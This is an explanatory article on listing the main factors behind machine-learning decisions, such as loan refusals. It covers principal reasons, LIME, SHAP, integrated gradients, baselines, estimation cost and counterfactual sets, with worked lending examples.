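# Explaining machine-learning decisions by listing their main factors, and why this works less well as more factors matter

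## What it means to explain a decision by its main factors

A factor list explains one machine-learning decision by naming the few inputs that mattered most to it. The standard example is a refused loan. In the United States, a lender who turns down an application must tell the applicant the main reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, publishes sample notices for this. The first form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a part for "principal reason(s)" that the lender must always complete. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, count 24 entries there, of which the lender ticks a few, such as "no credit file", "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit ...". If a scoring system made the decision, a lender who follows the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) also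 tells the applicant that the system gives each item of information a number and that the application did not earn enough points.

Software can turn the same kind of list into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a refusal letter that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote based on the three highest-scoring factors in one application. The lending model had put the applicant's risk at 70%, and approval required less than 25%. According to the letter, the strongest reason was the loan's length of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants. The second was a checking account holding no more than 200 Deutsche Marks. The letter ends by advising the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan.

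### Models, predictions and faithfulness

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function f that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes a description of a new case, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a prediction f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will default. Each of the d entries in x is a factor, which researchers usually call a feature. A factor can be a borrower's income or number of late payments, or, in other settings, a word or a pixel.

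The lender turns the prediction f(x) into a decision by refusing the loan when f(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. In the letter above, f(x) is 0.70 and τ is 0.25. An explanation may concern either the prediction or the decision, and changing a factor that contributes a lot to the prediction may not change the decision. The length of the loan may account for a large share of the 70%, but a loan of 18 months might still leave this applicant above 25%. The only way to find out is to run the model again on the changed application.

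Some models need no separate explanation. The textbook chapter *Explainability* gives the example of a scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It assigns points based on age at release, the number of prior arrests and whether one of them was for a misdemeanor, and a judge could add up the points by hand. Nobody can calculate the output of a neural network with several million parameters by hand, so developers run a second procedure after the decision that examines the model without changing it. This produces a post hoc explanation. Lists of factors are the most common kind for people outside the field, partly because they resemble the reasons a human official would give.

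A good list of factors is faithful, not just plausible. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. This doesn't depend on whether the model is right. A faithful explanation of a bad diagnosis shows the bad grounds on which the model reached it, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to trust the diagnosis.

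Shanklin and colleagues argue that the definition is incomplete, because only a definite claim can be accurate and a list of factors doesn't make a definite claim. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with a bankruptcy or a foreclosure on file, and an applicant might have both. "Bankruptcy" is a faithful explanation of the refusal if it means that the bankruptcy was enough to produce it, but not if it means that the refusal depended on the bankruptcy, since the lender would still have refused because of the foreclosure.

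*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* rates the loan letter as fully faithful because its values, directions and ranking are all correct. The directions and ranking come from attribution scores, which are numbers representing how much each factor raised or lowered the model's output. The rating therefore covers only how well the prose matches the scores. Whether the scores match the model is much harder to determine.

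### Available, relevant and named factors

Discussions of "complex models" and "short explanations" often confuse three counts: the number of factors available to the model (d), the number relevant to the decision at hand, meaning those whose values affected it, and the number that the list names. Suppose a lender's model takes in 300 factors, 40 of them affect one applicant's result, and the notice lists four of those 40. The applicant loses nothing when the notice omits the 260 factors that had no effect, but may lose something when it omits the other 36 that did.

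A large model can make simple individual decisions. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe someone who is refused a large loan because they have no credit history. The applicant has a job, a bank account and no criminal record, but the missing history outweighs all of these, and having one would reverse the decision. That one factor is enough to explain the refusal, even if the model contains many others. An explanation, decision or model is sparse when it involves only a few of the many possible factors, and the case for short lists depends on the decision being sparse rather than the model. The underlying idea, as Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) say in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, is that a person facing a decision does not care about variables that contributed nothing to it.

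This is a good point, but other factors can be relevant even when one could reverse the refusal. The job and the bank account presumably lowered the predicted risk, and if both had been weaker, a credit history alone might not have been enough. A short list can therefore correctly identify the few factors that would have changed the outcome while leaving out most of those that affected it.

A factor's relevance also depends on what it is compared with. Asking whether five years in the same job affected a decision means asking what would have happened with a different number of years, and someone has to choose that number. The reference values a method uses to measure contributions are called its baseline. If an applicant's job history equals the baseline, its measured contribution will be zero, even if the model gives job history a lot of weight.

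### Feature-highlighting explanations

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) introduced the term "feature-highlighting explanations" for all such lists. These explanations point the person affected to specific features that matter to the individual decision. Each type defines "matter" differently, and two types are well developed.

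The idea of principal reasons comes from US credit law. Official guidance suggests two ways to find them. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. These reasons tend to be vague. For example, a lender may list "length of residence" on a notice without saying that the period was too short.

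Counterfactual explanations come from computer science. A program searches for the nearest imaginary applicant whom the model would have accepted, and reports how that applicant differs from the real one. For example, it might report that the lender would have approved your request if you had earned $5,000 more. Finding the nearest applicant requires a common scale for different factors, such as income and years in a job. One lender's data might make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different explanations.

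The two types of explanation can pick out different factors even for the same model. Principal reasons are the applicant's most serious deficiencies, including those no one could fix soon, while counterfactuals identify where she fell just short. Barocas and colleagues observe that an applicant who receives only a counterfactual may get useful advice but never learn what counted most heavily against her.

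Both are deliberately partial. Neither gives the applicant the model, or even a full list of its factors. A learned model may use a very large number of factors, and advice to change all of them would overwhelm anybody. In its official commentary, the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite an old finding in psychology that people can handle about seven items at once. *Explainability* adds a technical reason. When hundreds of relevant factors combine through thresholds and joint effects, it may be impossible to separate their contributions, so developers settle for the most influential ones. Several different partial explanations of the same decision can then all be correct. In each case, the length of the list reflects what a reader can take in and doesn't show how many factors affected the result.

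Barocas and colleagues give five reasons why firms like to explain decisions this way. Developers can make the model as complicated as they want. The firm can keep the model secret, which protects its investment and makes the score harder to game. The person affected gets something concrete, either a justification or a set of instructions. Software produces the explanation without human labor, and the explanation appears to satisfy US and European law.

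Selbst and Barocas describe how lenders and insurers for decades used relatively few features and simple methods, probably giving up some accuracy, because they could then read the reasons for a decision directly from the model. A post hoc list of main factors removes this reason to keep models simple, which was one of the things that kept the number of relevant factors small.

### What people want from a list

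A list of factors can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. Much of the disagreement over whether these lists work arises because people don't say which purpose they have in mind.

People who want to challenge or appeal a decision need to know how that particular decision was made, as Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. The ground for an appeal is often a mistake in the data, such as a wrong age in a defendant's risk assessment. If the explanation leaves out the factor that was recorded wrongly, the person won't know to check it.

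An explanation meant to help someone change the next decision needs to give only one workable route, but it has to cover what the person must leave alone as well as what to change. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns from an explanation that she should raise her income. She takes a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, and the lender refuses her again. The model had used length of employment all along, but the explanation left it out because it needed no improvement.

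Developers use explanations to find errors in the model, and *Explainability* cites a 2020 study in which this was by far the most common use. Selbst and Barocas retell a well-known case in which a model for pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The association was real in the hospital's records because asthmatic patients came in earlier and were treated faster. Using it to decide who could safely wait for care would have been disastrous. A doctor who saw "asthma" among the reasons for a low-risk rating would know at once that something was wrong. Developers can also look at thousands of lists, so they can tolerate gaps in any one list that an individual applicant could not.

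The remaining purpose is to judge whether the decision was justified, which Zerilli regards as the aim of most research on explanation. Listing only easily changed factors can do harm here. If a decision depended largely on race, a counterfactual that mentions only savings and debt hides what an observer would object to. Selbst and Barocas stress that even a complete and faithful list shows only which factors counted, not why they should count. In the asthma example, doctors can use medical knowledge to judge whether the factor should count. If the model had instead linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, they would have little basis for judging.

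### The claim

Selbst and Barocas doubt that post hoc lists will work well "when the number of relevant factors grows beyond a handful", and add that this is most likely to happen where the lists would be most attractive. A firm that gives up a readable model usually does so for accuracy. If that accuracy comes from using a much wider range of factors, the wider range is both why the firm needs a post hoc list and why the list will be poor. Extended to joint effects and to deep learning, the claim has three parts, which need separate examination because one could hold while another fails.

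First, a short list covers less of the decision when many factors matter. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who imagined a scoring system that adds up points for eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. A better value on any factor would have secured the loan, so all eight are equally good reasons, and naming only four would be arbitrary. A list of all eight would be accurate and perhaps manageable, but if the same policy used 800 factors, the full list would be too long for the applicant to take in. This argument depends on how many factors are relevant to the decision, rather than how many are available. If large models mostly decide each case on a few factors, as Sun, Chen and colleagues believe, this part of the claim is much weaker.

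A list can also mislead when factors act together. In an additive model, the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each factor, so it makes sense to ask how large each term is. An interaction is a joint effect that is not the sum of separate effects. Shanklin and colleagues give an example on the log-odds scale, a standard way of expressing probabilities so that effects can be added. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's score by 4, but only when both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

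| Factor | Share after an equal split of the joint effect | Fall in the score if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A common scoring method splits the joint effect equally between the other two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two would have helped the applicant more, and if the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it. The number of factors isn't the cause, since there are only four. Even if the notice listed them all, the applicant wouldn't learn that two of them did their harm in combination.

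The third part of the claim is that both conditions are most common in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that passes inputs through many layers of simple computing units. Such models can take in every pixel of an image or every word of a document, and each layer combines the outputs of the one before. That makes this part of the claim plausible but does not prove it, because a network able to combine thousands of factors may still depend on very few in a given case. Lending, where factor lists have their longest history, may be one of the areas where this part of the claim applies least. Selbst and Barocas note that credit models in 2018 did not appear to be this complicated, probably because of the laws that require lenders to give reasons, and that experts had mostly chosen the factors by hand.

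## How methods score each factor's contribution

A factor list usually starts as a set of attribution scores, one for each factor. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are widely used methods for computing these scores. All three compare the model's output for the real case with its output for altered versions of that case, but they alter the case in different ways and can rank the same factors differently.

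Suppose a model uses income, debt and credit history to estimate the probability that a lender will refuse an applicant, and its estimate for one applicant is 0.80. To find out what a factor contributed, a program needs to see what the model does without it. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with other people's values. It might keep the applicant's income, take debt and history from each of 100 past applicants in turn, run the model 100 times and average the results. Let S be the set of factors that keep the applicant's own values, and v(S) the average output:

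v(S) = E[ f(x_S, z_rest) ]

Here x is the applicant, z is a person from the reference group, and E is the average over that group. Factors in S are "known" and the others are "absent". In this example, v takes the following values.

| Known factors | Average refusal probability, v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| History | 0.25 |
| Income and debt | 0.70 |
| Income and history | 0.35 |
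| Debt and history | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The 0.20 in the top row is the baseline, the average output for the reference group. Knowing only the applicant's income raises this average by 0.10, and knowing only the debt raises it by 0.20. Knowing both raises it by 0.50, so the two factors interact.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a single case, so LIME fits a weighted sum of the factors to the model's outputs for inputs near that case and uses each factor's weight as its score. LIME only needs to feed the model inputs and read the outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

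LIME first describes the case as a row of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a document, each switch is a word, which is either present or removed. For an image, each switch is a patch of similar pixels, which is either shown or grayed out. The program then creates altered versions by turning off random groups of switches, and queries the model on each one. Versions that resemble the original count for more. If D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and an altered version z, the weight of z is

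π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then looks for the sum g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_nz_n, with zᵢ equal to 1 if switch i is on and 0 if it is off, that minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

while using no more than K factors. Checking every possible group of K factors would take too long. LIME therefore picks K of them with Lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then calculates their weights by least squares.

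The lending example has only eight versions, so LIME could use them all. If each removed factor halves a version's weight, the scores are 0.256 for income, 0.356 for debt and 0.072 for history. If all eight versions count equally, the scores fall to 0.213, 0.313 and 0.063. The developer controls this weighting by choosing σ, so the scores depend on that choice as well as on the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the main words behind the prediction. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader could see from the list that the model had learned to use words that have nothing to do with religion.

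The LIME paper also describes cases that the method can't handle. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that matches it, although a developer can measure how badly the sum fits the altered versions and report this. Some behavior doesn't correspond to any of the switches. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the color of the whole image, which no list of patches can explain.

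The limit K keeps the list short enough for a reader to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant K and left other choices to future work. LIME therefore returns K factors even when the prediction depends on many more.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Several researchers later treated a model's factors as the team and its output as the winnings. Lundberg and Lee brought this work together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

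The calculation starts with no factors known and adds them one at a time until the model has the whole application. A factor's marginal effect is the change in v when it is added. This effect depends on which factors were added earlier. For example, income adds 0.10 if it comes first, but 0.30 if it comes straight after debt. No order is more correct than another, so a factor's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders.

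| Order of adding | Income adds | Debt adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Income, history, debt | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Debt, income, history | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Debt, history, income | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| History, income, debt | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| History, debt, income | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.217** | **0.317** | **0.067** |

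For n factors, the general formula for the score of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For income, this gives ⅓(0.10) + ⅙(0.30) + ⅙(0.10) + ⅓(0.35) = 0.217.

The three scores add up to 0.60, which is the difference between the applicant's 0.80 and the baseline of 0.20. Researchers call this property completeness:

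φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_n = f(x) − v(∅)

This property holds because the steps in each row of the table go from 0.20 to 0.80, a total of 0.60. LIME's scores don't have this property, and in the lending example they add up to about 0.68 or 0.59, depending on σ.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with completeness and two other properties. One is that a factor missing from the input scores zero. The other is that if the model changes so that a factor's marginal effect rises or stays the same in every combination, its score doesn't fall. This is a good reason to use Shapley values once v is defined, but the proof doesn't cover how to define v, and different definitions give different scores.

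They also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the altered versions have particular weights. The weight for a version with k of the n factors known is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors from n. The versions with no factors and with all factors have infinite weight, which forces the fitted sum to equal 0.20 and 0.80 at those points. In the lending example the other six versions each have a weight of ⅓, and the regression gives 0.217, 0.317 and 0.067 again. This method is Kernel SHAP. Its practical advantage is that every query helps to estimate every factor's score.

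Shapley values are easy to misread as the effect of removing one factor alone. Replacing only the applicant's debt with other people's values lowers the average refusal probability from 0.80 to 0.35, a fall of 0.45. Debt's Shapley value is smaller, at 0.317, because it also includes combinations in which income is absent, where debt has less effect.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. It moves all the factors gradually from a baseline input to the real one, rather than switching them on and off. At each point it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each factor changes slightly. Standard neural-network software calculates the gradient for every factor at once.

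The gradient at the real input isn't enough by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

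IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from x′ to x. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

A computer approximates the integral with a series of small steps. Usually 20 to 300 steps are enough to get within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly non-linear. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a developer can check the sum and use more steps if it is off. Each step covers all the factors together, so for large inputs this takes much less computation than Shapley values, which need 10,000 queries to add the pixels of a 100-by-100 image in just one order. Integrated gradients doesn't work for decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps.

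Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Suppose the output is the smaller of two factors, the baseline values are both 0, and the real values are 1 and 3. Along the straight path, the factor that ends at 1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever factor comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each one scores ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a variant with a different path, which can change the scores again, though they still add up to the change in output.

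In practice, scoring methods often disagree about how to rank the factors behind a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### From scores to a list

A program turns scores into a list of reasons for a refusal by keeping the factors that raised the risk, sorting them from highest to lowest score and cutting the list after the first few. In the lending example, a notice with room for two reasons would list debt and income, which together account for 0.533 of the 0.60, or 89%.

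Completeness applies to the full set of scores, so it no longer holds after the cut, but it does make the omitted amount easy to calculate. The lender could add that other factors account for the remaining 0.067. Without that figure, this applicant's notice could look the same as one sent to someone whose top two factors explain only a tenth of the result.

LIME chooses the K factors before it calculates their final weights, so those weights can include some of the effect of the factors it left out.

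### How the baseline changes the list

The list can change with the baseline even if the model and the applicant stay the same, because every score measures a difference from that baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) explains that in a linear model, f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_nx_n, the score of factor i is βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the factor's baseline value. SHAP and integrated gradients both give this result if they use the same baseline.

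Suppose a lender's risk score rises by 2 points for each $1,000 of debt, and falls by 1 point for each $1,000 of income and 3 points for each year of credit history. The table compares one applicant with each of the two averages that official US guidance suggests.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Score | Average near the pass mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $45,000 | $60,000 | 15 | $50,000 | 5 |
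| Debt | $18,000 | $16,000 | 4 | $10,000 | 16 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 7 years | 12 | 4 years | 3 |
| Total | | | 31 | | 24 |

A notice with two reasons would list income and credit history if the lender compared the applicant with all applicants, and debt and income if it compared the applicant with those near the pass mark. The lists differ because the comparison groups differ, even though both calculations are exact and this model has only three factors and no interactions.

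For images, developers often use an all-black image as the baseline. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's value minus its baseline value, so any pixel that is black in the real image scores zero, even if the model relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. An image of random noise would also meet this standard, but they note that black may make the edges of objects look cleaner. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros, which produces an input that doesn't correspond to any real sentence.

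Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the population average, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. SHAP users must also decide how to fill in the absent factors. If only an applicant's high income is included, the missing debt values can be drawn from all applicants or only from those with similar incomes. These approaches agree only when the factors are independent, and factors in lending data are often correlated. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist to help researchers report theirs.

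### The cost of exact scores

An exact Shapley calculation for a general model requires the value of v for every set of known factors. Each factor is either known or absent, so n factors give 2ⁿ sets, and each new factor doubles that number.

| Factors | Values of v needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that calculates a million values of v per second would take about a second for 20 factors and about 4 × 10¹⁶ years for 100. Each value may also require many runs of the model. If 100 past applicants supply the missing information, scoring 20 factors would take about 105 million runs.

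Some models have a structure that makes this unnecessary. For a linear model, the formula above gives the scores directly. For decision trees, the best-known shortcut is TreeSHAP. A decision tree applies a series of tests and gives a fixed output at the end of each branch. A factor's Shapley value for a sum is the sum of its Shapley values for the parts, so a program can score each branch separately and add the results. A branch that tests six factors involves only 2⁶ = 64 sets, no matter how many factors the model uses. A lender whose model consists of decision trees can therefore get exact scores even with hundreds of factors.

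There is no comparable shortcut for neural networks in general. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that computing the scores exactly is #P-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a method that is fast for every network. Some networks are much easier than others, but for most, developers estimate the scores from a sample.

### Sampling and its error

The simplest approach is to draw some orders at random and average the marginal effects across them. In the lending example, income's marginal effect ranges from 0.10 to 0.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A sample of 100 orders would estimate income's score with a typical error of about 0.012. Halving that error would take 400 orders, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A very small sample can easily produce the wrong ranking. Income has a larger effect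 than debt in three of the six orders, so a program that tried only one order would have an even chance of listing income first.

Kernel SHAP usually makes better use of a limited number of queries, because it uses each one to estimate every score. Leverage SHAP refines Kernel SHAP by changing how the sets are chosen. According to *RelShap* (2026), it first picks how many factors will be known, with each number about equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size.

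The number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. *Adalina* (2026) proves that versions of Kernel SHAP can guarantee this accuracy with a number of queries proportional to n log n / ε², where ε is the permitted error in the scores as a whole. Going from 20 factors to 100 multiplies this number by less than eight. The guarantee is cautious, requiring about 1.4 million queries for a 95% chance of keeping the error below 0.1 with 100 factors and an output between 0 and 1. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that Leverage SHAP needs fewer queries than Kernel SHAP as n increases.

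Actual query budgets are much smaller. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) compared estimators on eight datasets using 40 queries per factor. The approach that samples orders appears in its results as Permutation SHAP.

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Approximate error as a share of the scores' overall size |
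|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Tree MSR relies on the fact that exact Shapley values can be calculated quickly for decision trees. It trains a set of trees to imitate v, calculates their exact Shapley values, and then uses sampling to estimate a correction for the difference between the trees and v. Closer imitation reduces both the correction and the error in estimating it.

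These errors are small for most purposes, but they depend on how the factors combine. If v is a plain sum of separate effects, Kernel SHAP recovers the scores exactly from a modest number of queries. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports that Kernel SHAP had an error of about 10⁻¹⁴ on a linear function, but that extra queries stopped helping it much as the functions became more complex. Tree-based methods improved more slowly but eventually overtook it, reaching an error of about 10⁻² after 512 queries. Interactions therefore make the scores harder to estimate as well as harder to interpret.

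Newer estimators use queries more efficiently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved that the scores depend only on the differences between v for each set of factors and v for all the other factors. The lending example has four such pairs, such as income alone (0.30) and debt with history (0.45), and their differences are enough to calculate all three scores. The paper's method, OddSHAP, queries sets in these pairs and models only the differences. With about 100 queries per factor, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators across eight tasks with 14 to 101 factors. On the task with 101 factors, a crime dataset, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for sampling orders.

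A program can also choose each query based on the answers so far. *ShaplEIG* (2026) does this for models that are expensive to run, such as large models behind a paid interface, with a limit of 512 queries. Choosing the queries takes so much computation that a run of 2,048 could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with the pairing idea and is hundreds of times faster. Across 14 tasks, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many queries. The extra computation is worthwhile when a query takes a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner when a query takes a hundredth of a second.

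Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact scores, which for models with many factors have mostly been available only when the model is built from decision trees. Witter and colleagues used neural networks for their small datasets but switched to random forests, which are collections of decision trees, for 30 or more factors. Testing on random forests may favor an estimator that imitates the model with trees, as Tree MSR does. When Boetius and colleagues later obtained exact scores for larger neural networks, Leverage SHAP still beat Kernel SHAP, but Tree MSR's accuracy varied a lot between datasets.

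### Guaranteed bounds

Boetius and colleagues obtained those exact scores with VeriSHAP, which calculates a range that is certain to contain each Shapley value. It builds on software for proving that a neural network behaves safely across a range of inputs. VeriSHAP considers many sets of known factors together and works through the network layer by layer to find the lowest and highest outputs they could produce. It then splits the group into sets that include a particular factor and sets that don't, and repeats the process. The range narrows with each split, and the method can stop splitting a group once its bounds meet.

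Trying every set of factors was faster than VeriSHAP for networks with up to about a million sets. Beyond that, the standard program for trying every set ran out of memory, while VeriSHAP found exact scores for a network with about 34 million (2²⁵) sets in a median of 316 seconds. VeriSHAP also took 34 seconds to find exact scores for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches. That image has more than 10¹⁹ sets of patches, but the network's output was the same for many of them, so VeriSHAP could handle them in large groups.

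The difficulty of finding scores depends on the network as well as the number of factors. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 factors. For a dataset with 60 factors, it took 13 seconds to find each score to within 10% of the model's output, but it couldn't get within 1% in ten minutes. A margin of 10% may be too wide to rank the factors. If the output is 0.80, each score could be off by 0.08. In the lending example, scores that imprecise can still show that debt (0.317) mattered more than credit history (0.067), but not that it mattered more than income (0.217).

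## How methods choose a set of factors that decides the outcome

Attribution scores give each factor a number, but they don't show how changing some of the factors would affect the decision. Other methods return a set of factors with a defined effect on the decision. A counterfactual set is a group of factors that would have changed the decision if they had been different, with no unnecessary members. A sufficient set is a group of factors that, if held fixed, keeps the decision the same however the other factors vary within a stated range.

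The applicant in the earlier example has both a bankruptcy and a foreclosure, and the lender refuses anyone with either. Each one alone is a sufficient set, but the only counterfactual set contains both.

According to *Hard to Explain* (2024), a set of factors is sufficient exactly when no change to the factors outside it can reverse the decision. So if sufficient and counterfactual sets allow the same range of changes, every sufficient set must share at least one factor with every counterfactual set.

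### Counterfactual sets

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for the nearest accepted applicant into a formula. For a real case x and a desired output y′, the program looks for the imaginary case x′ that minimizes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′.

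The choice of d affects how many factors the explanation names. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how much factor k usually varies. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few factors, while adding up squared differences tends to spread it across all of them. They tried both on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student, the squared version changed all three factors. The absolute version left the earlier grades alone and changed only the exam score and race. A short counterfactual is therefore partly a product of the distance formula, and doesn't show that the model used few factors.

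A factor missing from a counterfactual explanation may still affect the model's predictions. In a study by Wachter and colleagues, a network gave Black students lower predictions, but the final counterfactuals for white students mentioned only the exam score. The researchers warn against treating such an omission as evidence that race was irrelevant.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define the set itself more exactly. They choose in advance a replacement value for each factor, such as the average. Let c be the original decision and C(I − E) the decision after replacing the values of the factors in E. Then E is a counterfactual set if

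C(I − E) ≠ c, and C(I − E′) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E.

The first condition means that changing the whole set reverses the decision. The second means that changing only part of it doesn't.

The program starts with no changes. It repeatedly takes the combination that has moved the score furthest toward a different decision and extends it by one factor. When a combination reverses the decision, the program checks all its subsets and keeps the smallest one that still reverses it. It then looks for other sets, stopping after 30 rounds by default. This search tends to find short sets early but may miss some.

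Sets of factors can show whether one change would reverse a decision or several are needed together, even when importance scores do not. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model with 12 factors on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a lender who refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval, so there were two counterfactual sets with one factor each. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, so there was one set with two factors. SHAP, applied to the decision rather than the predicted risk, gave both factors a score of 0.5 at both thresholds.

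### Many sets for one decision

When all 12 factors could change, this applicant had 15 counterfactual sets. Two contained one factor, twelve contained two and one contained four. Ten of the 12 factors appeared in at least one set, so many factors were relevant even though nearly every set was small. Another refused applicant had six sets. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for both applicants, but the only counterfactual set they shared was "the loan amount is too large".

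Somebody has to choose which set to report, and the number of sets to choose from can grow exponentially with the number of factors. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something they can't change, but this is impractical when there are thousands of sets rather than six. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the developer assign a penalty to changing each factor, so that the program looks first for the sets most useful to the reader.

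The choice of replacement values affects which sets a method finds, just as the choice of baseline affects scores. Compared with overall averages, both applicants had asked for unusually large loans. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced each value with one predicted from similar applicants whom the lender would have approved. Compared with those predictions, the loan amounts were normal, and each applicant's only counterfactual set was income, which was about $33,000 too low.

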